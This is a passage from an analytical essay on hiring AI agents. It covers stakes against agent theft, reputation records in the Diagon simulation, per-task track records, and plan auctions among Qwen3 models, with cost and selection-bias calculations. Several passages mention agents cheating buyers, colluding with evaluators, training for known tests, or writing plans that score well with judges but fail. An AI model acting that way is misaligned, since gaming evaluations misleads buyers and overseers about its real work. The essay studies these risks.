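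A stake can reverse the result. If the agent must lock up 30% of the amount it handles and loses that stake when it cheats, the theft yields only $400. Locking up the stake also costs an honest agent 3% of it, or $9, per period, which reduces the value of honesty from $600 to $510. Gatta and colleagues also prove that, in their model, a larger stake never makes an honest agent work harder and may make it put in less effort, because the extra business from a better reputation becomes less profitable.

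Their model concerns deliberate theft, and a stake that an agent loses only for fraud won't correct an overconfident forecast. Identities that are easy to create are still a problem for a buyer who wants to know an agent's success rate, because owners can keep the accounts with lucky records and discard the others. An agent that completes 60% of its tasks has an 8% chance of completing its first five. An owner who opens 20 accounts for copies of that agent has an 80% chance of getting at least one perfect record. A buyer who sees only that record will overestimate the agent for the same reason that the winning forecast tends to be too high. Requiring 20 completed tasks without a failure would make this trick almost impossible, but it would also shut out nearly all honest newcomers.

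### Hiring by price, proposal and reputation

Agents in Diagon, a simulated labour market built by Liu and colleagues, could use reputations when they hired each other. The 25 agents came from five model families, and each agent within a family had a different speciality, such as data science or document work. Before choosing, a hiring agent saw each bidder's price, proposal and payment history. Each market ran for 24 rounds, and the researchers repeated the experiment ten times.

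With trading, the value of completed work per task, after computing costs, was 58% higher than when each agent did its own tasks. This comparison covers the whole market, including the freedom to hire a specialist, so it doesn't show how much the reputations contributed. The hiring agents may have gained just as much from the proposals or from knowing each bidder's price.

A contractor's reputation in this market was the share of the agreed price it had received, so it depended on the judgement of earlier clients. Clients recognised excellent work and obvious failures, but for work with a true score between 0 and 0.5 out of 1, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16. They also underpaid 14% of the work that scored at least 0.5. Clients' mistakes could therefore damage a contractor's record, and a buyer who relied on that record would repeat those mistakes.

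When Liu and colleagues revealed each agent's model family, agents traded much less with other families, and neither the quality of work nor the agents' wealth improved. In another version, the market replaced its poorest agents with copies of the richest at six times the original rate, and both quality and wealth fell.

Track records would be more useful if they were kept separately for each type of task. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes this, with more weight on results from stricter checks. In its example, one agent has completed 92% of 500 debugging tasks, according to automated tests, and another has succeeded in 85% of 30 security audits, according to human experts. A single overall score would rank the first agent higher for a security audit, even though its debugging record is little evidence of how well it audits.

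But separate records contain fewer results, so they are less precise. The standard error is about 6.5 points on 30 audits, compared with 1.2 points on the 500 debugging tasks. A buyer who compares many short records will often pick an agent that was lucky. Shrinkage can reduce this error. Chishti and colleagues haven't tested their proposal. They list three unsolved problems: newcomers without records, collusion between agents and evaluators, and agents that train for known tests.

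### Plans instead of forecasts

A new agent has no track record, but a buyer can still ask it for a plan of the work, as in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*. In that paper, four Qwen3 models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters bid for 753 search and coding tasks, which take people from a few seconds to an hour.

Each of the four models gives every plan a score from 0 to 5. The auction combines these scores with a statistical measure of how varied the plan's wording is. It then subtracts an estimated cost, based on the model's price and the length of its plan, because longer plans tend to lead to longer and more expensive attempts. The plan with the best result wins provisionally. Models cheaper than the winner can study plans that won and lost earlier auctions, then revise and resubmit their own.

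The comparison includes several central routers, which choose a model from the task description without asking for bids. The prices are averages per million tokens, so total spending also depends on how many tokens each model uses.

| Method | Search tasks solved | Price | Coding tasks solved | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model for every task | 63.8% | $0.36 | 58.4% | $0.36 |
| Router that looks up similar tasks | 62.4% | $0.32 | 50.1% | $0.11 |
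| Router that predicts success and cost | 61.3% | $0.28 | 57.1% | $0.31 |
| Router that predicts the best model | 63.0% | $0.33 | 58.4% | $0.36 |
| Models run in turn until a checker accepts an answer | 61.0% | $0.51 | 50.4% | $0.57 |
| Plan auction without revisions | 66.4% | $0.24 | 59.9% | $0.27 |
| Plan auction with revisions | 67.3% | $0.21 | 61.1% | $0.27 |
| Best choice with hindsight | 77.9% | – | 68.4% | – |

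The full auction solved roughly 12 more of the 354 search tasks and 11 more of the 399 coding tasks than the largest model, at a lower price per token. This was about a quarter of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought. The paper calls the gains statistically significant, but its tests account only for the order of the tasks, so a different set of tasks might give a different result.

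The routers were also trained on only 68 search questions and 88 coding tasks, all from the easier end of the range. The router that looks up similar tasks averaged over the 50 nearest examples, which for search was most of its training set, so it could hardly adapt to the question. The auction used the same data but had only a few weights to set. The results therefore suggest that plans help when data are scarce, but they don't show that plans would beat a router with a large record of past work. Fradkin and Krishnan found no clear difference between a router and the auctions in their small trial, where agents bid with forecasts.

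Plans may work because they reveal some kinds of overconfidence. The largest model sometimes answered from memory when it should have searched, or skipped basic checks, and the paper reports that these problems were visible in its plans. A judge can notice a missing check in a plan but not in a bare forecast of 90%.

### When the best outside score is too high

Scores from a judge or a test also have errors, so selecting the highest one still tends to select an overestimate, as it did at Yahoo's exchange.

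An outside judge can still reduce the damage by applying one standard to every bidder, but only if its errors vary less than the agents' overconfidence. In the earlier example with five agents, skill varied by 5 points and overconfidence by 15, so the winner was only 1.8 points better than average and overestimated itself by an extra 16.5 points. If a judge's scores replace the self-forecasts and have random errors of 5 points, the winner is 4.1 points better than average and its score is 4.1 points too high. If the judge's errors are 15 points, the results are the same as with self-forecasts.

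When the buyer compares agents by test score, the error shrinks as the number of tasks grows. If five agents can each complete 60% of similar tasks, the highest of their scores will be too high by an average of 13 percentage points on a 20-task test, 6 points on a 100-task test and 2.5 points on a 500-task test. The buyer can remove this error by retesting only the winner on new tasks and using only the second score.

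*Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* doesn't report whether the winning plans' scores were too high, but the design gives some reason to expect that they were. A revised plan replaces the provisional winner only if it gets a better result, so cheaper models have another chance at a lucky score. These models also learn from plans that won past auctions, whether or not those plans led to correct answers, so they could learn to write plans that score well with judges but don't work. This didn't visibly hurt performance in the experiment, where the auction solved slightly more tasks with revisions than without them.

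Averaging several judges' scores reduces random errors, but not errors that all the judges share. The four judges here came from the same model family, so they may all overrate plans with the same weaknesses. As with forecasts, the buyer could measure the selection effect by also running some of the losing plans and comparing their results with those of winning plans that received the same score.

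### What the checks cost

Scoring plans takes far fewer tokens and much less time than doing long tasks. The plans, scores and revisions added an average of 669 tokens per search task and 1,042 per coding task, while the attempts used tens of thousands to millions. The auction took about 3.6 seconds on a server with eight high-end processors, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for an attempt. It accounted for about 1% or less of both total tokens and total time.

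The overhead matters more for small jobs. In Diagon, Liu and colleagues found that a contract for one task couldn't cover the computing cost of the agents' decisions about the trade, so each contract included ten similar tasks.

Running several agents and comparing their finished work costs much more. In the table, the method that runs models in turn cost the most for both kinds of task, yet solved fewer tasks than the largest model alone. Its checker was a small model that often misjudged long, complicated answers. A buyer with a reliable automatic test might do better, but would still pay for every failed attempt.

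Known-answer tests are expensive at first, but the buyer can spread the cost over later jobs. If an attempt costs $4, it costs $200 to test five agents on ten tasks each. That adds 20 cents per job for a buyer with 1,000 similar jobs, but $20 per job for a buyer with ten, which is twice the value of a $10 bug fix. The second buyer would need to share the tests with other buyers or use a cheaper check, such as having another model review the plans.
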